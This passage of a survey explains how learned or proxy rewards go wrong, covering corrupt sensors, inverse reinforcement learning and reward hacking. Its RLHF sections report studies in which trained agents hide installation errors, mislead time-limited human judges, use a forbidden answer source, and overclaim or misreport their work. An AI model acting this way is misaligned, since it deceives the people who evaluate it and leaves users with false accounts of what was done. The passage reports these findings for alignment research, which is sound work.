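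Some plausible assumptions don't much help an agent that maximises reward. Everitt and colleagues suppose that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can go anywhere and stay there, and that many states have a high true reward. Imagine a house with 100 rooms, of which at most two have faulty sensors. An agent that maximises observed reward goes to the room with the highest reading. A more careful agent treats the readings as evidence and maximises expected true reward, but after visiting every room it usually settles on one room too. If the faulty sensors are in that room and the room with the lowest reading, the first could really be the worst room in the house and the second the best. Both agents would then lose 0.99 of a possible 1 at every step. Choosing at random among the rooms with high readings, a method called quantilisation, loses much less.

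### Learning a state's value from somewhere else

The robot can learn the reward for standing in the shower only by standing there, where its sensor fails, so it never gets evidence against the faulty reading. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which the agent can learn the reward of one state while it is in another. For instance, the robot might ask someone in the kitchen whether it should spend the day in the shower.

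They prove that the agent can learn the true reward of every state in a finite time on average if it can always get from any state to any other and if, for each state, at least one of these conditions holds:

- The agent can observe the state's reward from a place that the designers know to be free of corruption.
- The agent can observe it from more than 2q places, where q is the largest number of states that might be corrupt.

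Under the second condition, at most q of the reports are wrong, so the majority is right. Suppose at most one room distorts what the robot hears. If it asks about the shower in three rooms, at least two of the answers are correct. If it asks in only two rooms and the answers differ, it can't tell which is correct. If an agent learns the true rewards this way and then acts on them, its average regret per step falls towards zero. Ordinary reinforcement learning satisfies neither condition unless there is no corruption, because the agent observes each state's reward only from that state.

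Some kinds of feedback are easier to decouple than others. News stories and novels can describe almost any state, and a robot can come across them in many places. A careful human evaluation can also cover any state, and the robot can receive it in the laboratory, where the designers have checked the equipment. Watching a supervisor is less reliable, because her actions mostly provide information about states that she can reach soon. Suppose there are two rooms, and whenever the robot watches the supervisor in the second room, it sees her trying to stay there, but half the time she ends up leaving. She may want to stay and often fail, or she may want to leave and the robot's camera may be wrong about what she is doing. The robot can't see anything from the first room that would help it decide between these explanations. If it considers a faulty camera less likely, it concludes that she prefers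 the second room and stays there permanently, which may be the opposite of what she wants.

Decoupling deals with errors that depend on where the robot is when it receives the feedback, but not with errors that all the feedback shares. If everyone in the house believes that a smell of bleach means a clean floor, the robot will get the same wrong answer in every room. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their impossibility result also applies to decoupled feedback unless one assumes limits on the corruption.

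### Goals that an experiment can measure

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) studies goals whose achievement the agent doesn't perceive. Someone in Dominica who donates money to prevent malaria in Africa has such a goal, since she will probably never see the person she saves. Some such goals are impossible to learn, even if the agent knows the reward of every state and no mistake is permanent.

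Kosoy's example has a starting state worth ½, a good state worth 1 and a bad state worth 0. The agent has two actions, left and right. One hypothesis is that left always leads to the good state and right to the bad state, and the other is the reverse. The agent observes the same thing whatever happens, so it can never find out which hypothesis is true, and the best policy under one is the worst under the other.

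Averaging the reward over the agent's beliefs hides this problem. If the hypotheses are equally likely, the averaged reward is ½ at every step. With a discount γ of 0.9, every policy then has a value of

½ + 0.9 × ½ + 0.81 × ½ + … = 5

The averaged reward gives the right expected value, as any reward averaged over correct beliefs does, but it gives the wrong regret. Regret compares an agent that has to learn its environment with a reference agent that knows the true environment from the start. Under the true reward, the reference agent always chooses the right action and earns ½ + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9.5, so the ordinary agent's regret is 4.5. Under the averaged reward, the reference agent receives ½ at every step even though it knows where each action leads, so it earns 5 and the ordinary agent's regret appears to be zero. An agent can therefore be optimal under the averaged reward without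 having learned anything about how to achieve the goal.

Kosoy avoids such cases by restricting which goals are allowed. The good and bad states in her example are only labels, because no experiment distinguishes them. She replaces labels with instrumental states. An instrumental state is a complete list of how likely each future observation is, for every way the agent might act. If two situations have the same list, they count as the same instrumental state and must have the same reward. An instrumental reward function R assigns a number to each instrumental state, is continuous, and satisfies

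R(pθ + (1 − p)θ′) = pR(θ) + (1 − p)R(θ′)

for any instrumental states θ and θ′ and any probability p. The left side is the reward of a blend of the two states, and the right side is the average reward of a lottery between them. No experiment can tell the blend from the lottery, so they must be worth the same. Continuity means that differences that show up only in the very distant future have almost no effect on the reward.

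Kosoy proves that for every instrumental reward function there is an experiment that measures it. An experiment consists of a policy that is certain to stop eventually and a score r for the history h that it produces. For a suitable policy and score,

R(θ) = E[r(h)]

where θ is the instrumental state at the start of the experiment. The score is therefore an unbiased estimate of the reward. A single experiment may be far off, but its errors average out to zero. The reverse is also true, since the average result of any experiment with a bounded score is an instrumental reward function. The goals that this definition allows are thus exactly those that some experiment can estimate without bias.

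Checking whether a goal has been met may destroy the result. Kosoy imagines an agent that pulls levers on the outside of a closed box to make paperclips inside it. The agent can open a shutter to look in, but this makes the machinery move wildly and ruins the paperclips. It can open the shutter occasionally to learn which sequences of levers work, but it has to leave the shutter closed most of the time to produce and keep paperclips. It therefore pursues paperclips that it will never see.

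The definition excludes some goals that designers may care about. If no action could reveal the virtual reality that Taylor and colleagues imagined, a virtual sandwich and a real one belong to the same instrumental state, so every instrumental reward function gives them the same reward.

An agent that can measure its reward may still fail to learn to maximise it, because experiments take time and some mistakes are permanent. Kosoy proves that the agent's average regret per step tends to zero as the discount γ approaches 1 if the environment is finite, the agent can always recover from its mistakes, and its experiments take a limited time on average. The agent in this theorem can see the state but doesn't know what it means for the goal. For example, a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight can see which balls are gold, but it has to find out by experiment whether gold is heavier.

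Goals about what happens after the system has been switched off don't fit this scheme. For example, a bodyguard robot might be able to save someone only by blocking bullets with its own body. Once the robot is destroyed, it observes nothing, whether the person lives or dies. Both outcomes are therefore the same instrumental state and have the same reward, so the robot has no reason to prefer a sacrifice that saves the person to one that doesn't. This is a problem for learning rather than planning, because if the designers supply a correct model and a true reward for every state, the robot can calculate what its sacrifice would achieve.

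Kosoy considers several ways around this problem. The designers could treat the robot as a ghost that keeps receiving observations after its destruction but can no longer act, although she thinks this is too fragile. They could allow rewards that no experiment can measure, but they would then lose the guarantee that the robot learns. She finds it more promising to have the robot consult an adviser before it does anything irreversible. The adviser would know which sacrifices are worthwhile, and if the adviser chose to switch the robot off, the robot would help. She expects that a guarantee can be proved for this design but leaves the proof to future work.

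### When seeing the reward has a cost

Designers can often find out how well a system has done, but checking takes someone's time. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that sees its reward for a step only if it incurs a query cost c. The agent earns the reward whether or not it looks.

An inspection is more worthwhile the longer the agent can use what it learns. Suppose a robot cleans an office every day. Its old method has a known value of 0.6 a day, and a new method is equally likely to have a value of 1 or 0. An inspection reveals the new method's value but subtracts 2 from the robot's total. Without an inspection, the robot keeps using the old method, for a total of 0.6n over n days. If it tries the new method on the first day and inspects the result, the expected value that day is 0.5 before subtracting the 2. From then on it uses the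 better method, which has an expected value of 0.8 a day. The expected total is 0.5 + 0.8(n − 1) − 2 = 0.8n − 2.3, so the inspection is worthwhile if the robot has at least 12 days.

The calculation becomes much harder when one look doesn't answer the question, because the value of looking today then depends on whether the agent will look again tomorrow and what it might see. According to Krueger and colleagues, the calculation is intractable even in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among the same few options, so they tested rules of thumb instead. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) relates the problem to a type of model in which the agent's beliefs are part of the state. Accepting a penalty to see a reward is then an action like any other, and it changes the agent's beliefs.

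In 2024, Parisi and colleagues introduced a more general setting, the monitored Markov decision process. The environment produces a reward at every step, but a separate monitor determines whether the agent sees it. The monitor has its own state, such as the battery level of a measuring device or the location of a human expert, and using it may reduce the agent's total reward. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives an example in which the agent can press a button to turn monitoring on or off, and loses reward while monitoring is on. The best policy is to go to the rewarding cell with monitoring off, even though the agent won't see the reward it collects. But an agent that doesn't yet know where the reward is has to turn monitoring on to find out, which it should not do once it knows.

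In some environments, no amount of money or effort reveals certain rewards. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of an agent that can move up to reach gold bars, right to reach a snake, or left to reach something it will never see. The left holds either another snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. The recommended agent assumes the worst about the left and takes the gold. This gives it the best guaranteed result, but the agent will always miss the treasure if it is there.

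Pessimism helps here because the agent can see that the gold is good. If it never sees any reward, every policy is optimal for some reward function that fits the evidence, and *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls such cases hopeless. An agent that sees the reward in some cases can learn a model of it and apply that model to the others. This works only if the unseen cases resemble the seen ones in whatever matters to the goal.

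In these examples, the monitor shows either the true reward or nothing. An agent can detect that a reward is missing and act cautiously, but the robot in the shower gets no such warning because a false reading of 1 looks the same as a true one.

### Separating what people want from how they plan

A system could also learn the goal by watching what people do. Methods that infer a reward function from behaviour are called inverse reinforcement learning. This inference is difficult because behaviour depends both on what people want and on how well they pursue it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) represents a person as a reward function R and a planner p that turns R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The system observes only π and has to infer both p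 and R.

In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls, meaning she pays to compare hands. She may want to win money and believe, from the odds, that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, from his confident manner, that his hand is better. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and both explain why she calls.

We would normally settle this by watching Alice in other situations, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this isn't enough in general. They suppose that the system already knows what the person would do in every situation. Even then, every reward function fits, because for any R there is a planner that turns it into the observed policy. Imagine a cleaner who always underestimates how long a job takes and goes home with the kitchen half done. She may want a clean kitchen and plan badly. But her behaviour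 also fits each of these explanations:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward function is.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, including leaving the kitchen half done, and she plans perfectly.
- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and she always chooses the worst action by that standard.

A system that acts on the wrong explanation can do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the bound from the corrupt-reward theorem applies here too, with the person's flawed behaviour in place of the corrupt reward. Whatever the system does, its regret is at least half the maximum under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

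Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any explanation of the cleaner's behaviour contains a program for that behaviour, since running the planner on the reward function produces it. We can also turn a program for her behaviour into any of the three explanations above by adding a few lines. In any reasonable programming language, all three are therefore almost as short as the shortest explanation. The true explanation also has an opposite of nearly the same length, which reverses both the reward function and the planner. In this opposite explanation, the cleaner wants a dirty kitchen but plans so badly that she cleans half of it.

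Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation is much longer than the shortest ones, but they call this a conjecture. The true explanation has to specify the strength of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people are willing to pay, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is irrational, so the explanation has to include a choice among their views.

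This part of the argument is weaker. A complicated explanation can still be the shortest one if the behaviour is complicated. If people's behaviour comes from wants and planning, the shortest program for it might consist of just those two parts, and the three strange explanations would be slightly longer. The reversed explanation is harder to exclude. A program that looks for the highest number in a table of benefits is about as long as one that looks for the lowest number in a table of costs. So even if we found such a table in the shortest program, we couldn't tell from the program's length whether the table lists what the person wants or what she wants to avoid.

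Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that machines can learn what people want. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. They must therefore share some assumptions that don't come from observation, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. A machine could start from similar ones. For instance, it might assume that a person plans in the same way in many tasks, as in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). This limits how far a planner can be tailored to one task, but it doesn't exclude the reversed planner, which can be equally perverse in every task. The system could still infer a reward function that favours the worst possible behaviour. Adding the assumption that people are usually closer to rational than to perverse excludes the reversed planner. Armstrong and Mindermann see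 promise in a method that starts with a nearly rational planner and then adjusts it to fit a person's systematic mistakes.

With suitable assumptions, a system can separate goals from other causes of behaviour. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) considers two people who want a robot to reach the top right corner of a grid but have very different beliefs about its best route. They disagree when they compare parts of routes, yet the method recovers the same reward function from both sets of choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models playing repeated games with a partner. It estimates both what a model values and how it decides, allowing for random lapses, a habit of repeating actions and a tendency to look only one step ahead. If a model has any other flaw, the method may mistake it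 for a preference.

How much a system can learn depends on which assumption about the person is true. Suppose she is still learning the job. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that if we assume only that her average regret vanishes over time, her behaviour in general reveals only her preferred action in each state. We might learn that she prefers mopping to everything else, but not what she would want if the mop broke. We can learn more if she is Boltzmann-rational, meaning she chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its value. Her mistakes then show how much she dislikes each alternative, and the error in the inferred reward function has a known limit that depends on how often she visits each state. But to choose in exactly this way, she would need to know the value of every action, which a learner doesn't.

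Impatience causes a similar problem. Many behavioural scientists think that people discount hyperbolically, so that a short delay matters a lot if it starts today but hardly at all if it starts in a year. Someone like this may sincerely plan to clean the kitchen tomorrow and put it off again when tomorrow comes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that such a person's behaviour doesn't contain enough information to identify the policy that would be best for her.

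Better models of human behaviour will reduce these errors, but *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) argues that no realistic model will be completely free of them. A modest assumption, such as that people are usually closer to rational than to perverse, rules out the reversed explanation but doesn't determine the true reward exactly. A system that learns from people's behaviour is therefore likely to have a reward function that is wrong in some situations.

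## What goes wrong when people judge behaviour they can only partly see?

When people can see only part of what a system does, training favours whatever looks best to them, even if something else would be better. The system may learn to hide its failures or to waste effort proving its successes. Designers can correct for some of this if they know what people believe about the parts hidden from them. But in some cases, even an unlimited number of judgements would fit both the intended goal and a harmful one.

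*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed to be holding it, so people approved.

### From comparisons to a reward

The usual method for training a system on people's judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI companies use to adapt language models to what people prefer. In its simplest form, a judge sees two courses of events, x and y, and picks the better one. A reward model learns to predict her choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the system to score highly under that model. The standard assumption is that she picks x with probability

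P(x over y) = σ(β(G(x) − G(y))), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

G is the true return, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If β is 1 and she picks x 73 per cent of the time, x's return must be 1 higher than y's. If she picks x 88 per cent of the time, it must be 2 higher. Skalse and colleagues proved that enough comparisons determine the return of every course of events up to a constant, so the learned reward ranks all policies correctly.

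This result assumes that the judge sees both courses of events in full. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, drop that assumption. In their model, the AI sees the full state, but the judge sees only a record o, such as a log file. She assigns a probability B(x | o) to each course of events that might have produced the record. These probabilities form the belief matrix B, which has a row for each record and a column for each course of events. Her estimate of the return is

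(B·G)(o) = Σ B(x | o) · G(x)

and her choices depend on these estimates. Standard RLHF ignores this, so it learns how good each course of events looks to her. I will write G_obs(x) for this apparent return and J_obs for its average under a policy. The trained system maximises J_obs instead of the true value J.

The judge's estimate is an average weighted by beliefs, like the reward on histories, R̂(h). Unlike a history, her record may leave out the actions, and then the right probabilities depend on the policy that produced it. Lang and colleagues show that J_obs equals J if the judge knows the policy and reasons perfectly, but judges rarely know the policy of a system that is still in training.

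### How hiding an error comes to look best

In the main example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. It can hide error messages by adding an instruction to the command. The return is 1 if the agent stops after the drivers, 11 if it installs CUDA successfully, −4 if the installation fails and the error is logged, and −5 if it fails and the error is hidden. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the judge can't tell whether the agent stopped or hid a failure. If she considers these equally likely, her belief matrix for what happened after the drivers is as follows, with the true returns in brackets:

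| Log entry about CUDA | Stopped (1) | Hid a failure (−5) | Logged a failure (−4) | Succeeded (11) | Her estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Error | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| Success | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 |

A hidden failure is worse than a logged one, but it looks better, at −2 instead of −4. If the installation succeeds half the time, the policies compare like this:

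| Policy | True value J | Apparent value J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF therefore trains the agent to hide errors. If p is the judge's probability that a silent log conceals a failure, she values a silent log at 1 − 6p. This is more than −4 whenever p is below 5/6, so the agent scores better by hiding errors unless she is at least 83 per cent sure that a silent log conceals a failure. When Lang and colleagues trained agents with a simulated judge, the agents' behaviour changed exactly where this calculation predicts.

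More suspicion doesn't always help. If CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But a judge who is 90 per cent sure that silence conceals a failure values trying to install CUDA and logging the likely error at −2.5, and stopping at only −4.4. RLHF therefore selects an agent that attempts an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything.

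Lang and colleagues define these two failures in terms of the judge's errors. The overestimation error of a course of events is how much better it looks than it is, or zero if it doesn't look better. The underestimation error is how much worse it looks than it is, or zero if it doesn't look worse. Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the averages of these errors under a policy. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows

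- deceptive inflation if its E⁺ and its J_obs are both higher, and
- overjustification if its E⁻ and its J are both lower.

Hiding errors when the installation has even odds of success is deceptive inflation. The installation fails half the time and then looks 3 points better than it is, so E⁺ is 1.5, compared with zero for the policy that logs errors. The pointless installation is overjustification, because it reduces E⁻ from 5.4 to zero and lowers the true value from 1 to −2.5. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

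Theorem 4.5 says that one of these failures must occur under certain conditions. The record must depend only on what happened, with no random noise. Take a policy that is truly best but doesn't look best, and another that looks best but isn't truly best. Compared with the truly best policy, the one that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. For every policy,

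J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs but a lower J than the truly best policy, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. This means that its E⁺ is higher, its E⁻ is lower, or both. A higher E⁺ combined with the higher J_obs is called deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ combined with the lower J is called overjustification.

Under the theorem, a limited view can still lead to a good policy, because the policy that looks best may also be the best. Even the best policy can look better than it is. The result also applies to direct preference optimisation, a common alternative to RLHF that trains a system on comparisons without a separate reward model.

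### Correcting for what the judge believes

If designers knew that the people watching the robot hand believed it was holding the ball, they could treat the approval as approval of holding the ball. Lang and colleagues ask how much an algorithm could learn this way if it knew B exactly and had unlimited comparisons. Their Theorem 5.2 says that a return function fits all the judge's choices if and only if it has the form

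G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ meets two conditions. It must average to zero in every row of the belief matrix, so that B·G′ = 0 and it never affects the judge's choices. It must also be a return that some per-step reward on states could produce. They call the set of all such G′ the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the comparisons determine the true return up to a constant.

In the CUDA example, some ambiguity remains even when the algorithm is given the judge's exact beliefs. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the judge's choices reveal only the average return of the two kinds of success. If she considers both kinds equally likely when she sees a success, returns of 111 with suppression and −89 without it fit her choices as well as the true returns of 11 and 11. An agent that maximised the first pair of returns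 would suppress errors.

In a similar example, an agent can remove the ambiguity. It installs Python and may then install NumPy, a Python library. The installer logs only errors by default, so a silent log means the agent either stopped after Python or installed NumPy successfully. Compared with stopping, success with the default log is worth 5 points more and failure 1 point less. The agent can also request a long log, which proves success but subtracts 1 point because the judge has to read it.

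Suppose NumPy installs half the time. Standard RLHF goes wrong whether the judge is sceptical or trusting:

- If she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that silence means success, the agent produces the long log she doesn't want.
- If she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance, the agent stops after Python and gets credit for an installation it never attempted.

But an algorithm given the judge's beliefs can work out the true returns. She can recognise both an immediate stop and an immediate failure from the log, and comparing the two shows that failing is 1 point worse than stopping. Rewards are per step, so the same difference applies after Python, and the algorithm can calculate the value of stopping there from the visible failure. If the judge then values silence at 0.5 more than stopping and gives success a 10 per cent chance, a quiet success must be worth 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 more than stopping.

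Nobody knows a judge's beliefs exactly, but if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to small errors in the inferred returns (Theorem 5.4). The bound on the error in the returns is proportional to the error in the beliefs, but the factor depends on the judge's beliefs and can be large. In the NumPy example, an algorithm that assumed 11 per cent instead of 10 would infer a value of about 4.5 for success instead of 5. If it assumed 5 per cent, it would infer 10.

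Lang and colleagues tested the correction with a simulated judge in four versions of these examples. The correction produced the best policy in three of them, while standard RLHF produced it in none. It failed in the CUDA example with even odds, where the agent still hid errors. The theory also predicted ambiguity in one of the three successes, and they attributed that good result to luck. They also construct a case in which a return function that fits all the comparisons leads to a worse policy than standard RLHF does.

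The correction is hard to apply outside such small examples because people don't assign probabilities to every possible course of events. Lang and Forré suppose instead that a judge thinks in terms of features, such as whether the hand is holding the ball, and assigns each record an amount of each feature. The ambiguity disappears if her beliefs about the records she sees are varied enough to span every combination of features that can occur. The designers can use a richer set of features in place of hers if a linear formula translates it into hers and agrees with her beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest taking such a set from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they haven't tested this.

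Designers could also show judges the full course of events in some cases, which takes more resources, or have them ask the system what happened. But *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, a sufficiently capable system learns to reproduce the evaluator's verdicts instead of answering honestly. Even a judge who sees all of the system's behaviour may misjudge its later consequences, a separate problem that *RLHS* (2025) studies.

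### What experiments have measured

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) measured how missing information affected a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. They generated comparisons from a known true reward, trained a reward model on them, and trained the robot on that model. The robot succeeded 97.3 per cent of the time when the reward model could use all the relevant features, but only 4.0 per cent of the time when the reward model couldn't observe the food. In that case, the robot brought the spoon close to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way.

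A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0 per cent of the time with the same limited view, so it could feed the patient without seeing the food as long as its reward depended on where the food went. The comparisons were also correct, because they came from the true reward. This experiment therefore shows what happens when the learned reward's input is incomplete, while Lang and colleagues study judges who see only part of the behaviour.

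A reward model can learn a poor reward even when it has access to all the relevant features. In another test of the same task, a model with this access predicted 97.6 per cent of new comparisons correctly, but the robot succeeded only 60 per cent of the time. The spoon approached from the front in most of the training examples, so the model learned to reward movement in that direction and favoured carrying the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

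Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave human judges only three minutes to check an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to check a program. After the model was trained with RLHF, the judges' approval rate rose by 6 to 9 percentage points for answers and 14 points for programs, but the share that was correct barely changed. The rate at which judges accepted wrong output rose by 24 points for answers, under one of two reward models, and by 18 points for programs.

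The judges could have found the evidence in the text or by running more tests, so a time limit can have the same effect as a restricted view. For example, in a pilot study for the programming task, judges wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write programs that were partly wrong but passed the judges' tests.

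These were small models, but newer and far more capable ones also give misleading accounts of their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on twelve recent models to review sets of files small enough to read in full. In 67.9 per cent of runs, the agent didn't open every file, even though reading a single distinctive line counted as opening a file. In 80.4 per cent of those runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap in its final response. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed deliberately planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file.

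The same thing happens in ordinary use. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the agents' own records. In 37 per cent of the reports, the records contradicted or didn't support at least one claim. In one session, an agent reported that it had fixed a database, but its code discarded every command meant to create the tables. The user found out only when the same errors came back.

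Neither study shows that training on a limited view caused the misleading reports, because both examined systems only after training. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer to showing a cause in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. They trained three small models on task success alone, and the models' use of a forbidden source of answers rose from under 1 per cent to over 99 per cent.

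### When a helpful assistant hides information

The problem can also be set up as an assistance game, in which a person and an AI assistant share a reward function that only the person knows. The assistant treats the person's actions as evidence about the reward, and acts to maximise that reward given its uncertainty. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study the version in which each side sees only part of the situation. They ask what happens when both sides follow the best possible pair of policies.

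This arrangement can remove the incentive to hide errors. In one example, an assistant tries to install CUDA on a machine with logging off, and succeeds half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs the experiment only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant turns logging on because it gains from her good decisions rather than from her approval.

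But the best assistant sometimes has to hide information. Suppose a person asks for a list of available CUDA versions and will install one of them. The assistant knows which versions work with her other software, but it can only remove entries from the list. If only one of four available versions works, she has a one-in-four chance of picking it from the full list, but she is certain to pick it if the assistant removes the other three. Emmons and colleagues call this observation interference, which means that the assistant chooses an action that gives the person less information than another available action would, although both have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. They prove that in some games, every best pair of policies involves interference.

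Removing versions from the list need not deceive the person. If she knows that the assistant removes incompatible versions, she can learn from the short list which versions work, which she couldn't have learned from the full one. More generally, someone who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world, even if interference makes her less certain. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of policies without interference if we judge interference by the assistant's whole policy, and what the person can infer from it, instead of by single actions. But a person who doesn't know the policy may wrongly conclude that the missing versions don't exist.

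The assistant in this example interferes because it knows something it can't tell the person. If she can observe everything it observes, or if it can send her unlimited messages, at least one optimal pair of policies involves no interference, even in single actions. In practice, messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect that assistants that can write to their users will still have an incentive to interfere.

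Other reasons for interference are harder to defend. Suppose the assistant wants to know whether the person prefers machines with graphics processors or ordinary machines, but only ordinary machines are available. It can make one of them look like a graphics machine and see which she picks. This helps it choose for her later, but if she trusts what the screen shows, she believes something false. The incentive disappears if the two can tell each other what they know.

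The assistant may also simplify a choice because the person makes mistakes. Suppose she must choose between two settings, one worth nothing and the other worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. She can learn which is better and by how much from the full manual, but only which is better from a summary. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she often chooses wrongly when the manual shows a difference of only 1. She gets about 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, so the assistant withholds the manual.

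How much the assistant should hide depends on how well the person chooses. Emmons and colleagues simulated a person choosing among five products when the assistant knew something about two of them that she didn't. If she chose almost at random, the best assistant hid four of the five, which made the choice for her. If she chose well, hiding four did more harm than good, because it stopped her from using much of what she knew herself. An assistant that underestimates a person's judgement will therefore hide too much from her, even if its objective matches hers exactly.

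## How much damage can a nearly correct objective do?

The damage from a nearly correct objective can range from none to unlimited. It depends more on whether optimisation leads the system to the objective's mistakes than on how many mistakes there are. Even a rough objective can work well if the system stays close to ordinary behaviour, but a very capable optimiser can do great harm with one that is right about almost everything.

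### Proxies that never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if it and the true reward put some pair of policies in opposite orders. Writing J₁ for a policy's value under the proxy and J₂ for its true value, this means that there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If there is no such pair, the proxy is unhackable, and a change that raises its value never lowers the true value.

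For example, suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable if the robot only chooses which rooms to clean. At worst, this proxy gives no reward for cleaning a useful room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning just the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms.

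The first proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic on half of all days and nothing on the rest earns 0.5 under both rewards. Cleaning the kitchen every day earns 1 under the true reward and 0 under the proxy, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

This happens with almost any proxy, for a geometric reason. Let F(s, a) be the average number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is

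J = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

so it is linear in the visit counts. We can picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward function as a direction. A policy's value is how far its point lies in that direction. Let u₁ and u₂ be the directions of the proxy and the true reward, both scaled to length 1 and restricted to the directions in which visit counts can vary. Now take a policy that gives every action some chance in every state, and shift its visit counts slightly in the direction

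d = u₁ − u₂

A shift along d changes the proxy in proportion to u₁ · d = 1 − u₁ · u₂ and the true reward in proportion to u₂ · d = u₁ · u₂ − 1. Since u₁ · u₂ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, it is less than 1 unless they coincide, so the shift raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The only exceptions are a proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, and a reward that is the same for every policy and so has no direction.

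Skalse and colleagues prove that the result still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that are nearly deterministic. Making the proxy more accurate doesn't help by this standard, but it makes mistakes rarer. If the angle between the two rewards is 1 degree, only one in 180 random small shifts raises one reward and lowers the other. A system that moves straight in the proxy's direction also gains almost as much true reward as it could. The danger is greater once the system reaches the limits of its time or resources, because it can then raise the proxy only by giving up something else, which the proxy may undervalue.

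The result changes if there are only finitely many policies, such as all the deterministic policies in a finite environment. If at least two of them have different visit counts, there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't rank all policies as the true reward does. We can find one by gradually turning the true reward's direction until two policies that it ranked differently first tie, before any pair has reversed. Small environments leave little room for such simplification. In one with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues found that a proxy could tie only one pair without becoming constant. Trained systems usually choose actions with probabilities, so the finite case mainly applies where designers can restrict a system to a list of approved policies.

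A hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to a bad policy, because the definition counts any disagreement between the proxy and the intended goal, even over policies that training would never find. For instance, a proxy for washing dishes gives a low score to a robot that solves climate change instead, but a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find that policy.

### Leaving out something that matters

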